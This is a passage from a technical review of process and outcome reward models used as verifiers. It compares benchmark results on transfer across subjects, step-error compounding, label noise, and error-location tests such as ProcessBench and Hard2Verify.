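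In the nine subjects far from mathematics, ContextPRM gained 6.5 points over majority voting, compared with 2.2 for VersaPRM. Changing only the input or only the labels improved on VersaPRM by about half a point, so most of the gain over VersaPRM required both changes. In mathematics, ContextPRM's accuracy was 2.2 points lower than VersaPRM's. Since both models used the same questions and solutions, limited subject coverage can't have been VersaPRM's only limitation.

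*ContextPRM* also reports that training on a single non-mathematical subject was enough to outperform VersaPRM. This suggests that the PRM learned something about reasoning that applies across subjects, since it had no labelled examples from most of the subjects it judged. However, the two PRMs differ in their labels and input as well as their training subjects, so the comparison doesn't measure how much accuracy a PRM loses on subjects missing from its training.

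### Transfer from mathematics to code

Transfer looks much better in a study of programming. In *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained one PRM on mathematics and another on code, both from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The mathematics data came from PRM800K and Math-Shepherd, filtered to steps where several language models agreed on the location of the error. For the code data, language models wrote solutions to programming problems and then labelled the steps. Each PRM chose one of eight solutions to each problem from four coding benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, averaged over the four benchmarks.

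| Policy | No selection | Majority vote | Mathematics PRM | Code PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 54.1 | 55.4 | 60.0 | 58.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 60.8 | 62.8 | 65.2 | 64.3 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 61.5 | 64.4 | 65.5 | 65.2 |

The mathematics PRM beat majority voting in 11 of the 12 combinations of policy and benchmark. It beat the code PRM in eight, tied with it in two and lost to it in two.

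The code PRM isn't necessarily a high standard to match, because the two training sets differ in quality as well as subject. The mathematics data include human labels and went through stricter filtering. The code PRM may have learned from noisier labels, so its results don't show how well a PRM trained on good code data would do.

The comparison with majority voting is more direct, but that baseline may be weak for programs. Majority voting counts matching final answers. All correct solutions to a multiple-choice question end in the same letter, but two correct programs rarely have the same text.

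Chen, Wang and colleagues also looked for a reason why a PRM might transfer. They measured how strongly each weight θ_i of a reference model F affects its output on a response s:

$$A_i(s)=\left|\theta_i\,\frac{\partial F(\theta,s)}{\partial\theta_i}\right|$$

Two responses count as similar if the same weights matter for both. Ordinary mathematics and code responses had a similarity of 26.75. When the mathematics PRM selected the mathematics responses and the code PRM selected the code responses, similarity rose to 30.95. When a PRM selected only one of the two sets, similarity was 29.07 in one case and 29.42 in the other. The researchers conclude that PRMs give higher scores to responses with similar underlying patterns. In one example, passages that reconsider earlier work received higher scores.

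This is indirect evidence about transfer, because each PRM selected responses in its own subject. Correct responses might also resemble one another more than incorrect ones do, whichever method selects them. Comparing the selected responses with other correct responses would show whether the PRMs give higher scores for something besides correctness. If they do, this could help when checking one's work improves solutions, but it could also reward text that only looks careful.

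Earlier results were less consistent. *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, December 2024) compared PRMs with ORMs at 9 and 32 billion parameters. The PRMs had step labels only for mathematics, but they were also trained on outcome labels for code and on human preferences between responses. They chose better solutions than the ORMs on MATH-500. The smaller PRM also beat its ORM on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, but lost to it on GPQA's science questions. The larger PRM had the opposite results on those two benchmarks.

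A result that changes direction with model size is weak evidence that transfer either succeeds or fails. It still led Hou and colleagues to use only ORMs as rewards in their reinforcement-learning experiments. They also recommended collecting step labels for every target task.

### Choosing between tool calls

When agents use tools, verifiers must judge a different kind of step, the tool call, which is a structured request to another program such as a search engine or a file system. A call can be wrong even if the agent has understood the task. In one example from *ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to copy some files into another folder. The copy command works only within the current folder, so the correct call changes folder first, while the incorrect one gives the command the files' full paths. Spotting this error requires reading the tool's description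 and keeping track of the current folder, skills that checking arithmetic does little to train.

ToolPRMBench turns four existing benchmarks for tool-using agents into nearly 1,000 choices between a correct action and a plausible wrong one. Random guessing would give 50% accuracy. Three mathematics-trained verifiers averaged 50.8% to 52.8%, and one trained for web navigation averaged 49.2%.

The results behind these averages differ widely between benchmarks. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 29.7% on GTA and 69.4% on ToolTalk, two of the four benchmarks, while Math-Shepherd scored 59.3% and 33.6%. GTA has 118 test cases and ToolTalk has 86, so the low scores are at least three standard errors below chance, and neither verifier was choosing at random. Each probably gave higher scores to text with some feature that went with right actions in one benchmark and wrong actions in another.

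Li, Yao and colleagues also trained three verifiers from Qwen3-4B on parts of the other two benchmarks, BFCL and ToolSandbox. The first learned by imitation to output the right choice. The second learned to imitate GPT-5-mini's explanations, followed by the choice. The third learned first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning with GRPO, in which it wrote its own reasoning and earned a reward of 1 for choosing the right action. The table gives accuracy in percent. GTA and ToolTalk were not in the training data.

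| Verifier | BFCL | ToolSandbox | GTA | ToolTalk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 30.1 | 37.8 | 63.5 | 66.2 |
| Imitating choices | 47.7 | 77.7 | 38.1 | 65.1 |
| Imitating explanations and choices | 57.7 | 83.0 | 55.1 | 56.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 86.4 | 70.0 | 84.7 | 73.3 |

Imitation helped on the familiar benchmarks but lowered average accuracy on the unfamiliar ones from 64.9% to 51.6%, or to 56.0% when the verifier also imitated explanations. Reinforcement learning raised average accuracy on the unfamiliar benchmarks to 79.0%. The researchers suggest that imitation picked up patterns specific to the training data, while reinforcement learning produced more robust judgements. It is fairer to compare the reinforcement-learning verifier with the one that imitated explanations, because both write reasoning before they choose. However, the reinforcement-learning verifier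 had an extra stage of training, and imitation is especially likely to overfit with 542 training examples.

The results on BFCL need more caution because some of the benchmark's labels may be wrong, or may follow a regularity that has little to do with good tool use. GPT-5 scored only 44.1% there, although it was one of three models that had checked the labels. The results on GTA and ToolTalk don't depend on BFCL's test labels, and the gain of 21 points on GTA is too large to be sampling noise. But the shift to these two benchmarks is narrower than one from mathematics to law, because the verifier still chooses between two tool calls, though the tools and tasks are different. GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Haiku still did better than the verifier on these benchmarks, averaging 84.9% and 92.3%, although neither had its specialised training.

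### Why the studies disagree

Mathematics-trained verifiers judged code well in one study and tool calls at near-chance accuracy in another, but they differed greatly in size. The verifier used by Chen, Wang and colleagues had 72 billion parameters, while the mathematics-trained PRMs in the other two studies had 7 or 8 billion. General ability helps even without verifier training. On ToolPRMBench, average accuracy rose from 43.9% for a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters to 63.0% for one with 14 billion. The 72-billion-parameter model had already learned a great deal about programming, and it was not tested as a judge before its PRM training, so the contribution of the mathematics labels is unknown.

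The baselines also differ. Hou and colleagues compared the PRM with an ORM trained on code outcomes, which is harder to beat than a majority vote among programs. The same PRM scores could therefore beat the majority vote but lose to the ORM.

Even the same PRM can get different results on the same subjects. VersaPRM's gain in the nine subjects far from mathematics was 3.3 points in its own evaluation with 16 solutions and 2.2 in *ContextPRM*'s. The number of solutions and the policy both affect how reliable the majority vote is, and so how much a PRM can improve on it. In the coding experiments, the mathematics PRM's lead over majority voting shrank from 4.7 points with the weakest policy to 1.1 with the strongest.

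A subject's similarity to mathematics probably matters as well, but its name is a poor guide to that similarity. The mathematics-trained PRMs gained at most 1.1 points on computer science questions in MMLU-Pro, less than the best of them gained in business. Many business questions involve calculations, while a computer science question may only test whether someone knows a definition. Writing a program is more like solving a mathematics problem, because each step has to follow from the specification and the earlier steps. A PRM trained on mathematics is more likely to help when a solution's errors are steps that don't follow than when they come from a missing fact.

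## Four kinds of verifier compared across fourteen domains

VersaPRM showed that step labels from many subjects can make a PRM more useful outside mathematics, but it did not show whether scoring steps works better in those subjects than scoring whole solutions. Lee, Lee and colleagues compared discriminative and generative versions of ORMs and PRMs under the same set-up in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*.

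### Training and results

The training data were VersaPRM's questions, solutions and automatically generated step labels from MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects. The PRMs learned from the step labels, and the ORMs from whether the final answer was right. In the main experiments, all four verifiers started from the same 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, a Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on output from R1.

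The discriminative PRM rates a solution by its lowest step score. The generative ORM writes an assessment that ends in "yes" or "no". The generative PRM writes a verdict on each step, stops at the first error, and ends in "yes" only if every step passed. For both generative verifiers, the score is the probability of "yes", averaged over ten assessments.

QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, wrote four example assessments of each solution for training. The researchers kept only the assessments whose verdicts agreed with the labels, a procedure called consensus filtering. An ORM assessment had to match one label, while a PRM assessment had to match every step label up to the first error. This left 171,780 assessments for the generative ORM and 94,156 for the generative PRM.

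Five policies then wrote 16 solutions to each test question. The table gives best-of-16 accuracy in percent.

| Policy | Majority vote | Discriminative ORM | Discriminative PRM | Generative ORM | Generative PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 48.4 | 61.1 | 60.3 | 65.3 | 59.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.5 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 70.1 | 67.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.5 | 64.9 | 64.9 | 70.0 | 64.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.0 | 61.9 | 61.3 | 64.6 | 62.2 |
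| Llama-3.1-70B | 72.0 | 72.2 | 72.6 | 76.0 | 73.8 |
| Average | 59.1 | 65.6 | 65.4 | 69.2 | 65.5 |

The generative ORM was best with every policy, and the two discriminative verifiers were practically equal. The generative PRM trailed the generative ORM by 3.7 points on average but matched the discriminative verifiers, though Lee and colleagues describe it as not competitive. It fell behind the discriminative verifiers only with fewer candidates, averaging 60.9% in best-of-4, against 62.1% for the discriminative PRM and 62.5% for the discriminative ORM.

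The generative ORM's lead has a price. It took 0.057 seconds per solution, more than 100 times as long as either discriminative verifier.

The researchers also applied the verifiers to other question sets without retraining them. On GPQA's science questions, the generative ORM was again the best. On medical and legal exams, both generative verifiers clearly beat the discriminative ones, though only two of the five policies did well enough to include. Generative verifiers also depended less on broad training data. When the researchers trained and tested each verifier on a single subject, accuracy dropped substantially for the discriminative verifiers but little for the generative ones.

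### The ranking in mathematics

For comparison, the researchers trained the same four kinds of verifier on PRM800K's human labels, starting from models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. On GSM8K and MATH problems, the generative ORM was slightly ahead of the generative PRM in best-of-N, followed by the discriminative PRM and then the discriminative ORM. With the smaller model, the discriminative ORM did worse than a majority vote.

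The generative ORM performed best in both settings. Outside mathematics, the discriminative PRM no longer outperformed the discriminative ORM, and the generative PRM dropped to the level of these two.

The two settings also differed in how solutions were labelled. People labelled the steps in mathematics, while a language model labelled them in the other domains. To train the ORMs, the researchers counted a PRM800K solution as correct only if every step was correct, but they judged MMLU-Pro solutions by the final answer alone. Best-of-N was scored on final answers in both settings, so the ORMs' training labels matched the test criterion only outside mathematics. This could explain part of the discriminative ORM's improvement relative to the PRM.

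### How step errors compound

Lee and colleagues argue that PRMs become less reliable on longer solutions because every additional step is another chance to misjudge one. Suppose each judgment is right with probability 0.95 and errors are independent. The probability that all 20 judgments of a 20-step solution are right is

$$0.95^{20}\approx 0.36$$

This calculation applies to rules that accept a solution only if every step passes, such as the generative PRM's final verdict or a cut-off on the minimum score. The table shows how often such a rule would accept a solution.

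| Steps | Accepts a solution with no bad step | Accepts a solution with one bad step |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 4.1% |
| 10 | 60% | 3.2% |
| 20 | 36% | 1.9% |
| 40 | 13% | 0.7% |

The verifier rejects a larger share of sound solutions as solutions get longer, but a sound solution remains 19 times as likely to pass as one with a bad step. More candidates offset much of this strictness. If one of two 20-step solutions is sound, the verifier accepts that one 36% of the time. If eight of 16 are sound, it accepts at least one sound solution 97% of the time. This may be why the generative PRM trailed the discriminative verifiers in best-of-4 but not in best-of-16.

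Errors affect other rules for combining step scores differently. Every misjudged step changes a product, and the errors add up on a logarithmic scale. An average dilutes each error, while using only the last score makes the result depend on a single judgment.

The 36% figure also assumes that the verifier's errors on different steps are independent. A verifier that misreads a question may misjudge many steps of the same solution, which concentrates its errors in fewer solutions. All 20 judgments would be right for 95% of solutions if the verifier's errors always occurred together, and for none if it made exactly one error per solution.

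*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that existing PRMs judge too many steps correct, because correct steps dominate their training data. If a PRM passed 99% of correct steps and 30% of bad ones, it would wrongly accept 25% of 20-step solutions with one bad step and wrongly reject 18% of sound ones.

Lee and colleagues also prove a result for products of step scores. Let f be the true probability that a solution is correct, f̂ the PRM's estimate, and δ_t the error in the logarithm of the score for step t. Then

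$$\log\hat f-\log f=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\delta_t,\qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T}\delta_t\Big)^{2}\right]\ge(\sigma^2-2k\rho)\,T$$

Here σ² is a lower bound on the average variance of the step errors. Only errors within k steps of each other may be correlated, and ρ limits how much they can cancel out. The expected squared error therefore grows at least in proportion to the number of steps T, even if the errors are not fully independent.

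The limit proved for outcome reward models (ORMs) does not depend on length, but only because the proof assumes that the variance of an ORM's error doesn't grow with length. The proofs also assume that a right final answer means every step was right, which excludes solutions that recover from a mistake.

### Evidence on length and aggregation

The measurements partly support the argument. On MMLU-Pro, the PRMs became worse than the ORMs at recognising right answers as solutions got longer. Across the 14 subjects, the generative PRM's gain over majority voting correlated at −0.61 with the average number of steps, compared with only −0.06 for the discriminative PRM. With 14 data points, only an absolute correlation above about 0.53 differs statistically from zero, so only the generative PRM shows a clear relationship.

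Changing the rule for combining step scores made little difference to the discriminative PRM, which suggests that combining them is not its main weakness. Averaged over the five policies, its best-of-16 accuracy was 65.4% with the minimum, 65.2% with the product, 64.5% with the last score and 64.1% with the mean. The last score may not be a fair test, because *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) and Zhang and colleagues both found that it works poorly for PRMs trained on human labels. But the mean avoids compounding and did no better than the other rules.

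*StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) compared rules for combining step scores on fixed sets of mathematics solutions, after deleting one step from one solution. The deletion changed which solution was chosen more often with the product than with the geometric mean, which corrects for length, by an average of 9.6 percentage points across seven scoring models and two benchmarks. But the two rules were about equally accurate on unaltered solutions scored by Qwen's PRM. Each chose a correct answer for 447 of 500 GSM8K problems, and on MATH-500 the product got 372 right and the geometric mean 369.

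### Right answers after a wrong step

PRMs can also reject a solution that contains an error but still reaches the right answer. Such solutions make up 15.3% of ProcessBench, and Lee and colleagues found that ORMs had higher F1 scores than PRMs on them. F1 combines the share of right answers that a verifier accepts with the share of its acceptances that are right. Larger base models raised the ORMs' scores and lowered the PRMs'.

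All the solutions in this test have right answers, though, so a verifier that accepted everything would score 100%, while a PRM that correctly found each error would score badly. Some of these solutions may not correct their errors. In the baker problem, for example, the false remark about half the batch never affects the answer.

The ORMs judged the intermediate steps as well as the final answer, since their scores dropped considerably when the researchers replaced those steps with steps from other solutions. They couldn't have learned to accept solutions that recover from an error from their training labels, because any solution with a bad step was labeled incorrect. Scoring the solution as a whole may have made them more tolerant of isolated errors.

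Different step labels could also make PRMs more tolerant. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) labels a step after a mistake as correct if it repairs the mistake or starts a sound new approach.

### How filtering removed long solutions

Step errors compound during consensus filtering as well. If QwQ had an independent 95% chance of agreeing with each step label, an assessment of a correct five-step solution would pass the PRM filter 77% of the time, and one of a correct 20-step solution 36% of the time. In practice, the PRM filter kept 28% of all assessments but only 13.5% of those in engineering, while the ORM filter kept 51% overall.

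The researchers measured the resulting shift in solution length with the Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which lengths would have to change to turn one distribution into another. The distance between the training and test solutions was 0.2 without filtering, 0.5 with the ORM filter and 3.1 with the PRM filter. In mathematics, by contrast, the PRM filter reduced the distance from 2.8 to 1.6.

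The shift was largest in engineering (12.7), chemistry (6.9) and physics (6.0), and much smaller in law (1.3) and history (0.6). The filter therefore did the most harm in subjects with long calculations rather than in those furthest from mathematics. The generative PRM also gained less over majority voting in subjects with a larger shift (correlation −0.63). But subjects with long solutions tended to have the largest shifts, so this correlation can't separate the effect of filtering from the effect of solution length.

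A looser filter, which no longer required agreement on every step, kept 45.5% of assessments and reduced the distance to 2.0. Best-of-16 accuracy on Llama-3.1-8B's solutions rose only from 64.3% to 64.8%, below the generative ORM's 70.0%. Either the remaining shift was harmful or length was not the main problem.

### Simulated errors in step labels

To test the effect of wrong labels, Lee and colleagues flipped some of the step labels in PRM800K. They varied the fraction of solutions affected and the probability of flipping each label in those solutions. They then measured how well PRMs trained on these labels recognised right answers on GSM8K. The discriminative PRM was highly sensitive to the errors, and the generative PRM was less so.

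The researchers suggest that random errors can act as a mild regularizer, discouraging a model from fitting its training data too closely. Filtering could be a simpler explanation. A flipped label will usually contradict QwQ's verdict, so if the researchers filtered after adding the errors, they removed most of the affected assessments before training the generative PRM.

Random flips also differ from many real labelling errors. A labelling model that gets a legal rule wrong will tend to mislabel every step that uses it. If QwQ gets the rule wrong in the same way, the filter will keep those errors. The generative PRM's robustness in the simulation may therefore not hold in law or medicine.

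The gap in label quality between mathematics and other domains is also uncertain. *VersaPRM* estimates that about 80% of solutions in PRM800K are labelled correctly, against 75% in its own data. The 75% comes from a small hand check and has a standard error of four to five points, so the two datasets could be equally accurate.

### Step judgments or step labels

Several results suggest that better labels would help. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) trained the generative PRM whose design Lee and colleagues adopted. They trained it on 1,000 assessments that agreed with human labels on mathematics. It outperformed discriminative PRMs trained on all of PRM800K by 8% on physics questions from GPQA and by 4.5% on programming problems. Judging steps can therefore work outside mathematics, although that comparison included no ORM.

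Lee and colleagues also had Gemini 2.0 Flash relabel VersaPRM's data, which replaced about 60% of the step labels. On Llama-3.1-8B's solutions, the relabeling raised the discriminative PRM's best-of-16 accuracy from 65.6% to 66.6%, compared with 65.4% for the discriminative ORM. The generative PRM gained only 0.6 points. The new labels may also contain many errors, so this is a weak test of what accurate labels could achieve. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) reports that, in mathematics, correcting noisy labels during training raised F1 for judging steps by up to 27 points.

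*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) trains a PRM on labels for whole solutions instead of individual steps, assuming that a solution is correct only if all its steps are. The PRM remained fairly good at finding errors in mathematics even when up to 20% of the solutions labelled correct contained mistakes.

Labels probably don't explain the whole difference, because the generative ORM also led slightly in mathematics, where people labeled the steps. But in *ScalePRM* (2025), policies trained on mathematics averaged 41.1% accuracy with rewards from a generative PRM and 33.5% with rewards from a generative ORM.

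The tests outside mathematics counted only final answers. Without human step labels for MMLU-Pro, they can't show whether the PRMs missed errors or correctly rejected flawed solutions that happened to reach the right option. They also favour ORMs, which are trained to predict what the tests measure. The October 2025 version of *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* notes that the results may not extend to open-ended tasks. Such tasks often have no final answer to check, so ORMs would lose the clean labels they had here.

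## Harder problems and stronger solvers

Mathematics has human step labels for problems ranging from grade-school to olympiad level, so researchers can test whether a PRM still finds mistakes as problems get harder within the same subject. However, difficulty rarely changes alone. Harder problems lead to longer solutions, and researchers often generate those solutions with stronger models, whose mistakes may be harder to spot.

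### Locating the first error

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the most widely used test. It contains 400 solutions to GSM8K problems and 1,000 to problems from each of MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. The last two sources are the hardest and include olympiad problems. Twelve open models wrote the solutions, and the researchers chose equal numbers with right and wrong final answers.

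Annotators with doctoral-level mathematical expertise then marked the first wrong step, using a reference solution. A step could be wrong because of a miscalculation, an invalid deduction, a misused concept or a missing justification. The researchers kept a solution only if three out of five annotators agreed on it. They discarded about 30% overall, which may have removed some of the hardest cases.

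The benchmark's F1 score combines two accuracies. One, a, is the share of flawed solutions in which the verifier picks exactly the right step. The other, c, is the share of sound solutions that it passes:

$$F_1=\frac{2ac}{a+c}$$

On Omni-MATH, Skywork-PRM-7B located the first error in 14.0% of flawed solutions and accepted 41.9% of error-free ones. Its F1, the harmonic mean of these two rates, is 21.0, whereas their ordinary average is 28.0. F1 penalises imbalance between the rates, so a verifier that accepts every solution scores zero.

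| Verifier | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained on PRM800K | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2-Math-1.5B, trained on PRM800K | 34.0 | 55.3 | 34.2 | 41.0 |
| Qwen2-Math-1.5B, trained on Math-Shepherd's data | 48.9 | 34.1 | 9.8 | 13.7 |
| o1-mini, a general reasoning model | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 |

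These scores date from 2024 and early 2025 and no longer represent the best verifiers, but they show how training affects a verifier's performance as problems get harder.

Skywork's PRM lost 50 points between the easiest and hardest sources. Longer solutions explain only a little of the drop. The PRM passed 82.9% of sound GSM8K solutions, which average 5.1 steps, so it wrongly flagged roughly 3.6% of steps. At that rate, it would still have passed about 76% of sound Omni-MATH solutions, which average 7.4 steps. The cut-off below which a score counted as an error may also have contributed, because Zheng and colleagues chose the one that worked best on GSM8K.

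The two small Qwen models come from *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (Sun, Du and colleagues, 2025). The one trained on PRM800K scored lowest on GSM8K, the easiest source, and on the third source, with nearly equal scores on the two. It scored highest on MATH, the source of PRM800K's problems. Its MATH score was 21 points above its GSM8K score, and its Omni-MATH score was 7 points above. Difficulty alone can't explain that pattern. PRM800K contains no GSM8K problems. Math-Shepherd's data do, and the model trained on them did better on GSM8K. A larger model trained on PRM800K also handled GSM8K well, so the unfamiliar source seems to have been a problem mainly for the small one.

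On Omni-MATH, the version trained on PRM800K scored 41.0 and the version trained on Math-Shepherd scored 13.7, although neither dataset was built from olympiad collections. The datasets differ in who labelled the steps, but also in which models wrote the solutions.

### Sampled labels on hard problems

Zhang and colleagues' comparison of sampled and judge labels avoids this problem because both sets of labels covered the same solutions. The ranking of the two reverses between easy and hard problems, which the average scores don't show. The table gives F1 on GSM8K and Omni-MATH, followed by the two accuracies used to calculate the Omni-MATH F1.

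| Training labels | F1, GSM8K | F1, Omni-MATH | First error found | Sound solutions passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling, 860,000 solutions | 74.0 | 19.8 | 12.1% | 54.4% |
| Judge, same solutions | 60.9 | 36.1 | 22.3% | 95.4% |
| Humans, PRM800K | 68.2 | 44.3 | 29.8% | 86.3% |
| Sampling, Math-Shepherd's data | 62.5 | 7.7 | 4.0% | 95.0% |

The PRM trained on sampled labels did better than the judge-trained one on GSM8K but rejected nearly half of the sound solutions on Omni-MATH. A PRM that had learned to predict success would be expected to behave this way. On hard problems, all eight continuations from a correct step often fail, which gives the step a bad label. Even a PRM that perfectly estimated the chance of a good label could therefore score a correct step below the 0.5 cut-off and report an error.

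Sampling also gives good labels to bad steps, because a wrong step can still lead to a right answer, and this can happen quite often on hard problems. Zheng and colleagues found mistakes in 3.5% of the GSM8K solutions with right answers, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. The solutions came from open models from 2024, and stronger solvers may have lower rates.

The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data was too lenient instead. On Omni-MATH, it accepted 95% of error-free solutions but found the first error in only 4% of flawed ones. So sampled labels don't always make a PRM too strict. Whether it becomes too strict or too lenient may depend on the training problems and on how often the sampling policy solves them.

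Sun and colleagues tried to correct for difficulty by comparing the success rate after a step with the success rate from the problem alone. In simplified form, their label is

$$\text{label}(s_t)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \hat V(s_t)/\hat V(s_0)>0.5\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here s₀ is the problem before any steps. A correct step on a hard problem can now get a good label even if success remains unlikely. In the baker problem, "4 × 12 = 46" lowers the value from 0.70 to 0.30, a ratio of 0.43, so it would correctly get a bad label. But the true remark about two and a half trays has the same value, so it would also get a bad label.

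Qwen2-Math-1.5B scored 30.0 on Omni-MATH after training on 50,000 steps labelled this way. That was more than twice its score with Math-Shepherd's data but 11 points below its score with human labels. The method also averaged two sampling models and took more samples on harder problems, so the ratio may not account for the whole gain.

Plain sampling remains weak in newer experiments. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) reports average ProcessBench scores of 27.7 for sampled labels and 36.6 for PAV, another automatic labelling method.

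### Why best-of-N can favour a weaker step checker

Best-of-N evaluation can hide these failures because it counts only final answers. Suppose a policy writes eight solutions to a hard problem. Three reach the right answer, each with an invalid step, and the other five reach wrong answers. A perfect step checker that ranks solutions by their lowest step score would reject all eight, so it would have to pick at random and would succeed 37.5% of the time. A verifier that missed the invalid steps but scored the correct answers highest would succeed every time.

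Zhang and colleagues tested PRMs on the 521 ProcessBench solutions that reach the right answer despite a wrong step. Of the 259 from Omni-MATH, Math-Shepherd located the error in 14.7%, Skywork-PRM-7B in 13.1% and a PRM trained on PRM800K in 28.2%. The researchers' own 72-billion-parameter PRM located it in 64.5%.

The same PRM barely beat an outcome model of equal size in best-of-8, averaging 69.3% accuracy against 68.9%. On ProcessBench, the PRM scored 78.3 and the outcome model 38.9. The ProcessBench comparison is hardly fair, because the outcome model wasn't trained to judge partial solutions, but the two models would have looked almost interchangeable from best-of-8 alone.

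Zhang and colleagues also found that four public PRMs gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions. They interpret this as a drift from judging the process to judging the outcome, caused by optimising PRMs for best-of-N. A PRM trained to predict success could show the same pattern without that drift, because a failing solution is less likely to recover as it nears its end, and an accurate value estimate should therefore fall.

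### Keeping only labels that agree

To address this, Zhang and colleagues kept a solution for training only if sampling and the judge placed the first error at the same step. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions remained. The resulting PRM did much better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the sampled labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. Best-of-8 accuracy hardly changed.

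Filtering for agreement with sampling therefore saved data, but didn't clearly improve on the judge's labels. On a larger set of 3 million solutions, hard and soft labels gave similar results before filtering, but hard labels were clearly better on the 1.5 million solutions that remained. Zhang and colleagues suggest that noise had masked the difference, and that soft labels below 1 for correct steps make correct and incorrect steps harder to tell apart.

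The PRMs they released were trained on filtered data with hard labels. On ProcessBench, the 7-billion-parameter version scored 73.5 and the 72-billion-parameter version 78.3. The larger one beat GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI (61.9), but not o1-mini (87.9). On Omni-MATH the two PRMs scored 66.3 and 71.1, so scoring steps does not inevitably lead to the steep fall seen in earlier PRMs.

### A weaker policy's labels on a stronger policy's solutions

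Sampled labels also depend on the policy that writes the continuations, so a verifier trained on them may underrate steps from which only a stronger policy can reach the correct answer. In *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested verifiers on solutions from stronger policies than those used to generate the training labels.

Their label lies between the soft and hard versions. If p is the share of 16 continuations that succeed, the label is

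$$r=\frac{1}{\eta}\ln\left(1-p+p\,e^{\eta}\right)$$

When η is close to zero, r is close to p. As η grows, r approaches 1 for any p above zero. With p = 0.3 and η = 2, the setting for the weaker policy, the label is 0.54.

The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 in percent. The last column is the share of the policy's single-attempt failures that best-of-64 removed.

| Policy that writes the solutions | Policy behind the labels | One attempt | Best-of-4 | Best-of-64 | Failures removed |
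|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-MetaMath-7B | Same | 29.4 | 34.8 | 41.3 | 17% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | Same | 42.8 | 50.8 | 53.5 | 19% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL | Mistral-MetaMath-7B | 51.0 | 52.6 | 57.0 | 12% |
| OpenMath2-Llama3.1-8B | DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | 66.2 | 69.1 | 70.4 | 12% |

The verifiers still helped the stronger policies, but less than they helped the policies they had learned from. With OpenMath2, accuracy stopped improving after eight candidates. A verifier trained on soft labels peaked at 69.3% with 16 candidates and fell to 68.3% with 64.

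The researchers suggest that the verifier gives low scores to steps from which the weaker policy would have failed. Since they ranked each solution by its lowest step score, one such step could give a correct solution a low rank. But an ORM trained on Mistral's solutions also did worse with more candidates from DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL, falling from 55.2% with 16 candidates to 53.4% with 64. The ORM's labels depend only on whether the final answer is right, not on what a weak policy could do next. Unfamiliar solutions may therefore cause some of the decline, although a drop of 1.8 points on 500 problems is weak evidence.

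The experiment also lacks a matched control, a verifier trained on each stronger policy's own solutions, which would show how much the mismatch lowered accuracy. Improvement also slowed for DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct, which gained only 2.7 points between 4 and 64 candidates even though the verifier's labels came from that same policy.

### Checking frontier models' proofs

By late 2025, general models were writing olympiad proofs, which often have no final answer to compare. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) contains 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 recent competition problems. Human experts spent more than 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps. They marked a step wrong if it lacked sufficient justification or relied on an earlier mistake.

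The table gives the benchmark's scores for finding the first error, labelling every step and judging whether the whole solution is correct. All three scores use ProcessBench's formula, which combines accuracy on incorrect items with accuracy on correct ones.

| Verifier | First error | Every step | Whole solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 69.7 | 85.8 | 89.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 60.6 | 74.6 | 83.7 |
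| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5 | 83.1 | 85.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 37.3 | 52.9 | 70.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 37.3 | 35.5 | 64.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 32.5 | 42.4 | 57.6 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 8.4 | 34.1 | 29.8 |

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B had scored 78.3 on ProcessBench. Pandit and colleagues describe its 37.3 as worse than random guessing, which they set at 50. That baseline is too high for locating an error. A verifier that flipped a coin to decide whether a solution had an error, then picked one of about nine steps at random, would score only about 10. The PRM could still find some errors, but it was far less able to do so than on ProcessBench.

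The step-by-step scores are less fair to Qwen's PRMs. In their early training experiments, Zhang and colleagues removed every step after the first error, whereas under Hard2Verify a verifier must also mark later steps wrong if they depend on that error. The first-error test is not affected by this difference.

Weak general models failed by accepting nearly every step as correct. Llama-3.3-70B scored 58.0 on ProcessBench but 2.5 on Hard2Verify's test of identifying the first error. Hard2Verify has harder mathematics, more proofs and stronger solvers, any of which could help explain the drop.

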